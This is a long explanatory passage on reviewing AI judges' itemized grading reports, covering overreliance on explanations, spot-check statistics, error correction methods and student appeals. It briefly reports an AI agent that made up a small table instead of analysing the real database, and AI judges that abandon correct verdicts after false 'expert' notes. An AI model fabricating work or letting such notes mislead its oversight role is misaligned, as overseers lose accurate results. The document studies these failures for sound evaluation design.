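People often treat an explanation as a sign that the answer has been checked and found correct. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Most had help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or written reasons.

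Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% without them and 88% with the AI's highlights for its chosen answer. But on beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the law school questions, a researcher had written a short supporting argument for every option, so wrong answers came with arguments as polished as those for right ones.

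Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised accuracy on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes easy to spot and learned to rely on it less.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often accept wrong advice because they choose to save effort. They argue that people check an explanation when that is much easier than doing the task themselves. The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

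In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which took real effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them took too much work. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer.

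The two sets of findings are compatible. A maze route that goes through a wall looks wrong to anyone who follows it, while a good argument for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. Itemized reports can contain both kinds of error. If a program marks the invented kidney quotation as missing from the ibuprofen answer, the reviewer can see the problem immediately. But a false pass that rests on a real and relevant quotation may, like the law school argument, have no visible flaw.

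*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of help on a task close to checking an itemized report. People checked facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched each answer in a keyword search, and a third had a language model's explanation.

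Both shortcuts saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people with the whole article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. The reliance on explanations seemed worse for complicated answers, though Irons and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The result favours quotations over written reasons, but a separate search program had picked the paragraphs, whereas an AI judge picks its own quotations and may leave out the ones that count against its verdict.

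Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested longer explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
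|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. The table only partly supports this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with full reasoning and with arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by 4 points, which could easily be chance with 25 people per group. Still, people accepted wrong answers least often when shown the case against them, which most itemized reports leave out.

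### Complete tables and exact numbers

A report with a verdict in every row covers only the criteria in the rubric, even though it looks complete. Working through a list can also make a reviewer feel that the whole job is done.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a similar effect in a pilot with an AI model that looks for security flaws in code. Each test was a pair of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and the model had to judge both correctly. It got 10 of 30 pairs right on its own and 11 with notes from a code analysis program. When the researchers turned the notes into a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it called more functions safe after working through the items. This was a small pilot with one model, so it shows only that the risk exists, and a teacher might behave differently.

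Exact totals can mislead in a similar way. If a rubric has 20 criteria worth 5 points each and 90% of verdicts are right, an average report contains two wrong verdicts. Each moves the score by 5 points, so a score of 85 out of 100 is far less certain than it looks.

A judge's confidence figure doesn't necessarily help readers spot a wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. An AI judge rated the work 25% complete and reported 0.90 confidence. When given a false note that an expert had found the work complete, the same judge investigated less and rated it 95% complete, again with 0.90 confidence.

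In *Beyond Accuracy*, the model Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it. Because these averages are so close, the reported confidence is almost useless for judging whether a verdict is right. This example shows that exact numbers can deserve little trust, but it doesn't show how much reviewers trust them.

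### How review becomes sign-off

Over time, a reviewer may start approving reports without examining them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers some clues about who does this. It followed 77 people through three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. People who let little of it into their work tended to read the task carefully first, and they worked more independently after checking the chatbot's response, while those who let in a lot kept going back to the response. The equivalent good habit for a marker would be to read the essay and the rubric before opening the report.

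Incentives matter too. In another of their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. A marker who has hundreds of reports to approve and never hears about missed errors has little reason to check carefully.

Auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities by the time Michael Power, a professor of accounting, published *The Audit Society* (1997). Power argued that auditors often examine an organization's control systems and paperwork instead of the quality of its work. Organizations then reshape their work to make it easy to audit, and the audit reassures people whether or not it uncovers much. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

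AI grading could have the same problem. A university could truthfully record that every verdict has a quotation, every quotation passed an existence check and a member of staff approved every report, even if many of the grades were wrong. Developers might also favour criteria that are easy to support with quotations and drop harder ones such as originality.

One reply to Power is that bad audits are a reason to reform auditing rather than abandon it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund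 and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The paperwork already existed, but it became informative once false reports were likely to fail a test. Power's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a review process that nobody tests.

### When the reviewer is a model

A second AI model often reviews the first one's verdicts, and it can also be misled, though not always toward acceptance. *Beyond Accuracy* asked five models to review an assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. When a requirement was broken, the screen always showed a customer review that revealed it. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work, from none to a detailed one in which it falsely claimed to have double-checked the broken requirement.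 They also varied whether each customer review named the restaurant it described. The study produced 4,551 usable judgments.

The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however thorough the account sounded. But when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the models also rejected 39% of good recommendations when given no account and 60% when given the most detailed one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad (d′) barely changed, but their threshold (c) moved toward rejection. Two Claude Opus models changed little, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to 96%.

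The stated reason for about 60% of these false alarms was that the restaurant in a customer review couldn't be identified. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated that problem and cut the false alarms considerably, though three of the five models still rejected more good work as the accounts grew longer. Itemized reports should therefore label every quotation with its criterion and location. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the evidence of an error is hard to find.

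Brown and colleagues found a different weakness in AI judges that grade other AI systems' work. The judges could run code, search databases and open files. Each judge graded the work normally, then graded it again with a note saying that an expert had already reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how often the judges abandoned correct verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts reversed after a false note |
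|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) |

The most accurate judge was also the easiest to mislead. In one case, a judge confirmed that an AI agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work because the "expert" had. Brown and colleagues had three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, sort the reversals by type. The models classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals as this kind of deference, in which the judge finds the right answer and then overrides it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and task sets.

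A note from another AI judge influences a model less than a note from an expert, but it still has an effect. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the types of error in failed work. When a note said that an expert had found further types, Sonnet added 80% of the types it had previously left out. When the note credited an earlier AI judge instead, it added 38% of them. A reviewing model that can see the first judge's verdict could be influenced in much the same way.

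In their main study, Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits in which 11 model configurations received true or false notes about code. A false assurance said that a safety check existed when it didn't, and a false alarm said that a check was missing when it was there. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same code. The largest drop for any model was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they sometimes improved it because the model searched for the check and found it.

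DeepSeek's model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three quarters of each. So it could identify most false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked.

Brown and colleagues found roughly the reverse. False claims of failure misled the judges more than false claims of success on four of their five sets of tasks (61% against 34% on database tasks). The two studies' results may differ because of how specific the claims were. Liu and Gao's false alarms were about a specific check that was supposedly missing, which a model could find in the code. The only claim in Brown and colleagues' notes was that some requirements were unmet, and a judge can nearly always find something to criticize. A reviewer of an itemized report could settle "no painkiller named" by searching for one,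 but would have nothing definite to look for with "insufficient depth."

### Testing the remedies

Requiring evidence for each criterion, the most obvious remedy, did little. Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each and pass the work only if every requirement had support. False notes then reversed 16% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the figure to 5%. But the notes had also led the judge to correct 30% of its own mistakes, and the warning reduced that to 12%. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, which gave it an unfair advantage.

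Having people judge before they see the verdict prevents anchoring, but it may only make them more sceptical. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before they saw an AI's explanation, for example by making them wait. People then accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) likewise concludes from this line of research that such measures reduce overreliance without helping people decide when to rely on the AI.

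Liu and Gao tried the same idea with DeepSeek's model, having it audit the code first without notes and then with them. This raised its accuracy under false assurances by only 5 points. It also made true notes slightly more useful, so auditing without notes first may still be worthwhile when most of the evidence is good.

A supervisor can plant some wrong verdicts in the reports and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 50 of them and about 20 are still in the reports. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which would leave between 8 and 48 real errors.

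Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of an accurate judge face the same problem, because they rarely see a mistake. But planted errors may raise reviewers' false-alarm rate, which a supervisor should track. *Beyond Accuracy* and Irons and colleagues used planted errors to measure reviewers, but neither tested whether planting them improves later reviewing. In student marking, someone must remove every planted error before the grades go out.

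The best evidence for showing failed checks first comes from Liu and Gao. They had DeepSeek's model check each note against the code in a separate call, then gave the auditing model a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, accuracy when the notes gave false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In earlier development tests, removing the contradicted notes helped about half as much as showing them.

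The separate call seems to matter. Rewording the assurances in the notes as claims that still needed verifying looked even better at first, raising accuracy from 64% to 82%, but on new code the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant.

Liu and Gao compared showing failed checks with hiding them, but didn't vary their order. Their result and the blue route in the maze make it reasonable to guess that failed checks should go at the top of a report, but a reviewer might then assume that everything else had passed. With an exact-match check, the ibuprofen report would open with verdicts 2 and 3, whose quotations aren't in the answer. A reviewer might fix those two and miss verdict 4, which the check never tested and which wrongly says that the answer names no other painkiller.

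## How many verdicts to check, and which

Checking every verdict in an itemized report saves little time, so the large savings come from checking a few verdicts and trusting the rest. That works only if the accuracy of the checked verdicts reliably indicates the accuracy of the others. This assumption is the sixth premise of the case for itemizing.

### What a random spot-check can show

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a judge's verdicts are wrong, and a reviewer checks a random *n* of them from a much larger set. If errors are independent, all *n* verdicts are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

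chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When 5% of verdicts are wrong, 60 checks give a 95% chance of meeting an error. Rarer errors need far larger samples:

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Suppose the reviewer finds no errors in 60 verdicts. If the true error rate were 4.9%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so 4.9% is the upper 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives almost the same answer.

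*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests for harmful AI behaviour. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts and another to 0.05%. The second model is only 1.3 times as likely as the first to get through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, so a clean test barely distinguishes them. Similarly, if a judge very occasionally passes an answer that omits a life-threatening drug interaction, a few hundred random checks of its grades will reveal almost nothing about how often this happens.

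With most current judges, a reviewer is unlikely to draw a sample with no errors. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 will find no errors only about twice in a thousand attempts. Reviewers usually end up with an estimate of the error rate, which is rough when the sample is small. Finding 6 errors in 60 verdicts suggests an error rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%. Finding 30 errors in 300 verdicts narrows the interval to between 7% and 14%.

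### When reviewers miss errors

These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every wrong verdict. If the true error rate is 5%, a reviewer who catches only half of the errors, and never rejects a right verdict, will find errors in about 2.5% of the verdicts checked. That reviewer has a 78% chance of finding at least one error in 60 checks, and needs 119 checks to raise that chance to 95%. If the reviewer finds no errors in 60 verdicts, the upper bound on the true error rate is 9.7%, twice as high as for a perfect reviewer.

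Reviewers also reject some right verdicts, which makes the judge look worse than it is. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for both kinds of mistake. In terms of error rates, it is:

true error rate = (share of verdicts rejected − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If reviewers reject 6.8% of the verdicts they check, and they catch half of all errors but wrongly reject 2% of correct verdicts, the true error rate is (0.068 − 0.02) ÷ (0.5 − 0.02), or 10%.

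To use the correction, a supervisor has to know the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate. The supervisor can estimate the hit rate by planting errors, and the false-alarm rate by using verdicts that experts have confirmed. Both estimates are uncertain, and Choi and colleagues point out that checking more verdicts doesn't remove this uncertainty. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, a single review of each verdict generally can't establish the error rate. Someone has to review some verdicts again or have an expert settle them.

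### Verdicts on the same work

Verdicts on one essay can go wrong together, for example because the judge misread its argument or worked from a bad transcription. The tenth verdict on that essay then adds less information than the first. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people compare AI answers, gives the standard formula. If a reviewer checks *m* verdicts on one piece of work, and *r* is the correlation between errors in any two of them, the variance of their average is:

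(σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here σ² is the variance of a single verdict. When *r* is 0, the factor in brackets is 1 and every verdict counts fully. When *r* is 1, the factor is *m*, so *m* verdicts count as only one. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of AI models' cultural values, credits to Kish. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

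If a reviewer checks ten verdicts on each of 30 works and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 verdicts count as about 107 independent ones. If the reviewer finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.8%, compared with 1% for 300 independent verdicts.

The 0.2 value is an assumption, and each grading system needs its own estimate. Sunkavalli's average halo correlation of 0.26 for essays scored in one call is loosely comparable. Clustering can have a larger effect than this. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it made standard errors up to three times as large, which is like losing eight ninths of the sample.

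Spreading checks over many works usually saves time. With the invented review times used earlier, checking ten verdicts on each of 30 works takes 240 minutes. Checking one random verdict on each of 107 works gives the same effective sample size in about 150 minutes, because most verdicts are "met" and take only half a minute each.

Thirty works is also too few for some of the usual statistical methods. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, which *GYROval* reports as a common minimum. In the simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave confidence intervals of the right width at every sample size tested.

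Errors also cluster by criterion. A judge that misunderstands what counts as "advises asking a doctor" may make the same mistake on every answer. Checking that criterion on 100 answers could then make the fault very clear, but would reveal little about the other criteria.

### Separate samples for different verdicts

Stratified sampling can ensure that a spot-check covers every kind of verdict. The reviewer divides the verdicts into groups, checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of all verdicts. As an invented example, suppose a judge issues 1,000 verdicts and a reviewer checks 50 of each type:

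| Verdict | Issued | Checked | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 700 | 50 | 5 | 70 false passes |
| Not met | 300 | 50 | 10 | 60 false fails |

The estimated error rate is 130 out of 1,000, or 13%. The raw rate in the sample, 15 errors in 100 checks, is higher because "not met" verdicts make up half the sample but only 30% of the total.

The false passes and false fails also nearly cancel, since the judge marked 70% of the criteria as met and the true figure is about 69%.

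A simple random sample can leave one kind of error almost untested. Sixty random verdicts from this judge would include only about 18 marked "not met". Even if all 18 were right, up to 15% of the judge's "not met" verdicts could still be wrong. A school that worries about students unfairly losing marks would need to check about 60 "not met" verdicts, which take longer to check, to lower that bound to 5%.

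The balance between the two errors also changes with the quality of the work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect AI answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its pass rate is too high if fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low if more are. A judge that seems unbiased on a strong class's essays could therefore be too generous to a weak class.

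*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia, used separate samples to audit its AI judge. A human expert reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on whether Wikipedia supported a claim, 33 each of "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The expert rated 37 claims "supported", 24 "refuted" and 38 "insufficient", which suggests that the judge returned "refuted" too often. Equal groups of 33 are good for comparing types of verdict, but estimating the overall error rate would require weighting each group by how common that verdict is.

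Reviewers can also group verdicts by how many points the criterion is worth. An error on the 3-point kidney criterion changes the score three times as much as an error on the 1-point painkiller criterion. If both have the same error rate and the aim is to estimate how far scores are off, the kidney criterion should get three times as many checks. Reviewers might check every verdict on a safety criterion.

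### Grouping by confidence

Reviewers can also group verdicts by the judge's confidence and sample at random within each group. Choi and colleagues tested this by simulating audits of 200 answers from GPT-5.5, which had answered 80.5% of 8,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. The model's confidence figures don't have to be accurate for this to work, because reviewers use them only to form the groups, and people judge the answers.

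| How the 200 checks are divided | Typical error in the estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally among confidence groups | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| In proportion to group size and variability | 2.41 points |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula. Grouping by confidence therefore helped only slightly, and dividing the checks equally among the groups made the error considerably larger because most answers were in one or two groups. The third method, Neyman allocation, sends more checks to groups in which right and wrong answers are evenly mixed. It needs error rates that the reviewer doesn't yet know, so here it serves only as a benchmark for the other two.

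An AI judge's confidence may be a poor guide to its errors. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well the decision model Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones on seven sets of graded text. The AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of them. On the seventh, a set of essays by English learners, it was 0.49, which is no better than chance.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend starting by grouping items by the AI's scores and dividing the checks in proportion to group size. Uneven sampling sometimes did better in their tests, but it did worse when the AI was confident about items on which human ratings varied, because those items then got too few checks.

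### Correcting an average

A spot-check can also correct a statistic based on all the AI's verdicts, such as the share of a model's answers that warn of kidney harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. A person checks a random sample, and the average difference between the AI's verdicts and the person's gives the correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it for yes-or-no verdicts in a form equivalent to this:

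corrected rate = *A* − (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ(*aⱼ* − *hⱼ*)

Here *A* is the share of unchecked verdicts that are "met", and *n* is the number of verdicts that a person checks. For each checked item *j*, *aⱼ* is the AI's verdict and *hⱼ* is the person's, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

Suppose an AI judge marks 80% of 10,000 unchecked criteria as met. A person checks 200 more, each from a different work. The AI marked 164 of these as met, but the person finds 20 false passes among them and 6 false fails among the rest, so the correct count is 150. The AI's count is 14 too high, which is 7% of the sample. Subtracting 7 percentage points from the 80% gives a corrected rate of 73%.

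The person's 200 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 75%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 5 points, which would take around 290 human verdicts to reach without the AI.

A refinement called PPI++ relies on the AI's verdicts more heavily the better they track the person's. Here it gives 73.6%, with a margin of 4.7 points. Stratifying by verdict type gives the same estimate. In the sample, 144 of the AI's 164 "met" verdicts were right, and 6 of its 36 "not met" verdicts should have been "met"; the estimate weights these shares by 80% and 20%. Using both methods adds little because they draw on the same information. Liu and colleagues found that after grouping items by AI score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

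Researchers have begun to build this method into tools for AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents free software that corrects averages, confidence intervals and common significance tests. The software requires at least 15 human labels from a random sample. When the squared correlation between the AI's scores and people's is 0.4, adding the AI's scores helps about as much as having 50% more human labels, which is close to the gain in the example. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings of AI models in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

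Arawjo also shows why the correction is still needed when AI scores agree closely with people's. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, significance tests on uncorrected AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a small but steady bias looks like a real effect when there is little random noise to hide it. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings but didn't eliminate them.

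A correction from one set of work may not suit another. In the example, the judge passed 40% of unmet criteria (20 of 50) and failed 4% of met ones (6 of 150). Suppose the next batch is weaker, with only half of its criteria truly met. The same judge would mark 68% as met, and subtracting the old 7 points would give 61%, still 11 points too high. Lee and colleagues prefer an older formula that uses the two error rates separately:

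corrected rate = (AI's rate − share of unmet criteria passed) ÷ (share of met criteria passed − share of unmet criteria passed)

This gives (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ (0.96 − 0.40), or 50%. This method works only if the judge's two error rates stay the same, so a new version of the judge needs a new sample. Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two methods when the checked sample comes from the same batch.

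The older formula can also require more human labels than a direct random check. Choi and colleagues tested it on a set of text questions with 56 pairings of models, one answering and the other judging, and it needed fewer human labels in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge will save labels because, like percent agreement, it can be high for a judge that accepts nearly everything.

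None of these methods corrects an individual grade. A company can use them to learn that its model passes 73% of criteria instead of 80%, but they don't restore the marks a student lost to a false fail.

### Random or targeted checks

To fix as many errors as possible, a reviewer should check the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested whether disagreement between AI judges helps locate these errors. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. The researchers averaged the five marks for each answer and compared the average with human marks.

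The 20% of questions on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total marking error, and the top 5% contained 19%. If people marked the top 20%, the average error on the remaining questions would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% across all questions.

The method was much less effective on other kinds of work. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.85 on these questions, but 0.40 on university exam questions, 0.13 on scientific plots and −0.28 on essays. Yeadon and colleagues explain that when a question has one right answer, models that disagree can't all be correct. Disagreement about an essay may reflect only different tastes, and using it to pick which essays to check did worse than picking them at random. Using disagreement to choose which verdicts to check is therefore more promising for a criterion such as "names an alternative painkiller"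 than for one such as "argues persuasively".

Checking the verdicts on which judges disagree also misses every error that they share. On 13 of the physics questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers gave zero, and on nine they did the reverse. Because the models agreed, a person would check these 22 questions last, yet they account for about 15% of the total error. In one case, the answer gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as about 4 million newtons instead of 28 million, apparently because it left out air pressure. When the models received the official solutions, the shared false passes fell from 13 to 2, but the shared false fails rose from 9 to 12.

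Relying on a single judge's confidence leaves similar gaps, because other judges usually repeat Jev's most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that sending Jev's less confident verdicts to another inexpensive AI judge never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence cut-off in hindsight.

In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) chose which verdicts to check in another way, using handwritten thermodynamics exams from 252 students. A statistical model predicted whether each student would earn each rubric item from the student's ability and the item's difficulty. If the AI's verdict was too far from the prediction, a person graded the item. In one version, people also reviewed every item the AI marked incorrect, so only a person could deny a student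 credit. The AI's grades accounted for about 91% of the variation in human grades when it did half of the grading, and 96% when it did a fifth.

This approach could miss false passes more often for strong students than for weak ones. A step marked correct is less surprising when the student is strong, so a person is less likely to check it.

Targeted checks alone can't show how often the judge is wrong overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 verdicts look suspicious, and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 800. That makes 100 errors in all. Suppose also that a reviewer has time for 100 checks.

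| Where the checks go | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 verdicts at random | 10 | 3.0 points |
| Suspicious verdicts only | 30 | No estimate possible |
| Half to suspicious verdicts, half to the rest | 17.5 | 2.8 points |

Checking only suspicious verdicts finds the most errors, but it neither finds nor counts the 40 errors among the other verdicts. Splitting the checks between suspicious verdicts and the rest finds far more errors than a simple random sample and estimates the overall error rate slightly better. For that estimate, the reviewer has to choose verdicts at random within each group and weight the results by group size.

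### Checking verdicts or whole grades

A reviewer can also spot-check holistic scores by regrading some of the work. If regrading takes a hypothetical 10 minutes per work, the reviewer can regrade 30 works in five hours. In the same time, the reviewer could check about 214 separate verdicts, each from a different work. Checking verdicts also shows whether the errors are false passes or false fails, which a regraded total can hide.

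Checking individual verdicts has the greatest advantage over regrading totals when the judge misunderstands a criterion. If half of its verdicts on that criterion are wrong, checking five of them gives a 97% chance of finding an error. Regraded totals would show the same fault only as an occasional difference of a point or two, with nothing to connect it to that criterion. Subtler faults take many more checks. Spreading 214 checks over ten criteria leaves about 21 for each, and even if all 21 verdicts are right, the upper bound on that criterion's error rate is still 13%.

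Some works still need a complete review. Checking verdicts from different works can't show how errors combine in one student's grade, which matters most near a pass mark. With ten verdicts per work and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the number of errors per report has 2.8 times the variance it would have if errors were independent. Some students would then get perfect reports while others got several wrong verdicts. A complete review can also catch faults that no criterion covers.

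## Contesting and appealing an AI grade

A spot-check can find errors that nobody complained about, but it leaves most verdicts unread. Students can check some of the rest, since they know what their essays contain and have a reason to look for verdicts that wrongly took off marks. The seventh premise of the case for itemizing is that someone can act on such a mistake, and whether a student can do so depends on the procedure for objecting.

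### Four kinds of challenge

| Challenge | What the student asks | Who usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Why did I get this grade? | The teacher or exam board |
| Rescore | Would another marker give the same grade? | A second marker |
| Appeal | Was the grade wrong, judged by a stated standard? | Someone with the power to change it |
| Legal challenge | Did the institution break the law? | A court or regulator |

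A student who makes a query requests only information, though the answer may give them grounds to challenge the grade. A student who requests a rescore doesn't have to argue anything, because a second marker grades the work again. An appeal needs grounds, such as a verdict that contradicts the essay. Courts rarely mark the work and mostly consider whether the institution followed the law and its own rules. The names vary in practice. England's "review of marking", for example, is a rescore judged by the kind of standard used in an appeal.

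### What a successful challenge needs

Suppose a pharmacy student wrote the ibuprofen answer and wants a higher mark. If the report says only "8 out of 10, sound advice," the student can do little more than ask for a regrade. If it gives a verdict for each criterion, the student can give a specific reason: "Verdict 4 is wrong. The last sentence recommends paracetamol." The person deciding the appeal can check that without regrading the whole answer.

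The student also needs to see the exact wording of the criterion and the version of the work that the judge graded. If the judge graded a faulty transcription, a student who looks only at the original handwriting won't understand the verdict or know what to object to.

Whoever decides an appeal should be independent of the first judge. A second run of the same model isn't independent, and even a different model often repeats the first one's mistakes. A person is better placed to decide, provided they judge the disputed criterion before seeing the AI's verdict, since seeing an earlier mark tends to pull the new one toward it.

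The decider then needs a standard of review, which sets how wrong a verdict must be before it changes. Any standard would overturn verdict 4, but a verdict on a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" is harder to review. Under a fresh-look standard, the second marker's opinion replaces the first whenever they differ. Under a reasonableness standard, the first verdict stands unless no competent marker could have reached it. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1991 that examiners may not mark a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong. That rule is useful because AI judges commonly penalize valid methods that the rubric doesn't list.

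The last requirement is a remedy, which here is one more point for the student. But if the judge overlooked paracetamol because it recognizes only the American name, acetaminophen, other students have lost the same point, and most of them won't appeal. A good remedy would include rerunning that criterion for the whole class.

### Rescoring requests in Texas

Texas has had one of the largest disputes over machine-scored writing. The state's school tests, called STAAR, include short written answers and essays. Since December 2023, an automated engine has given the first score to each answer written in English.

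Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the engine as a program that learns from answers people have already scored and is designed to give the score a person would. It also produces a confidence value and flags unusual answers, such as those that mostly copy the reading passage. It isn't a language model that reads a rubric and explains its verdicts. The agency told The Austin Chronicle for *Making the Grade* (2026) that the engine isn't AI of the ChatGPT kind, and Walter Stroup, an education professor, replied that it is still machine learning. The case shows how people challenge a machine's holistic scores, but not how well they do when they challenge an AI judge's itemized reports.

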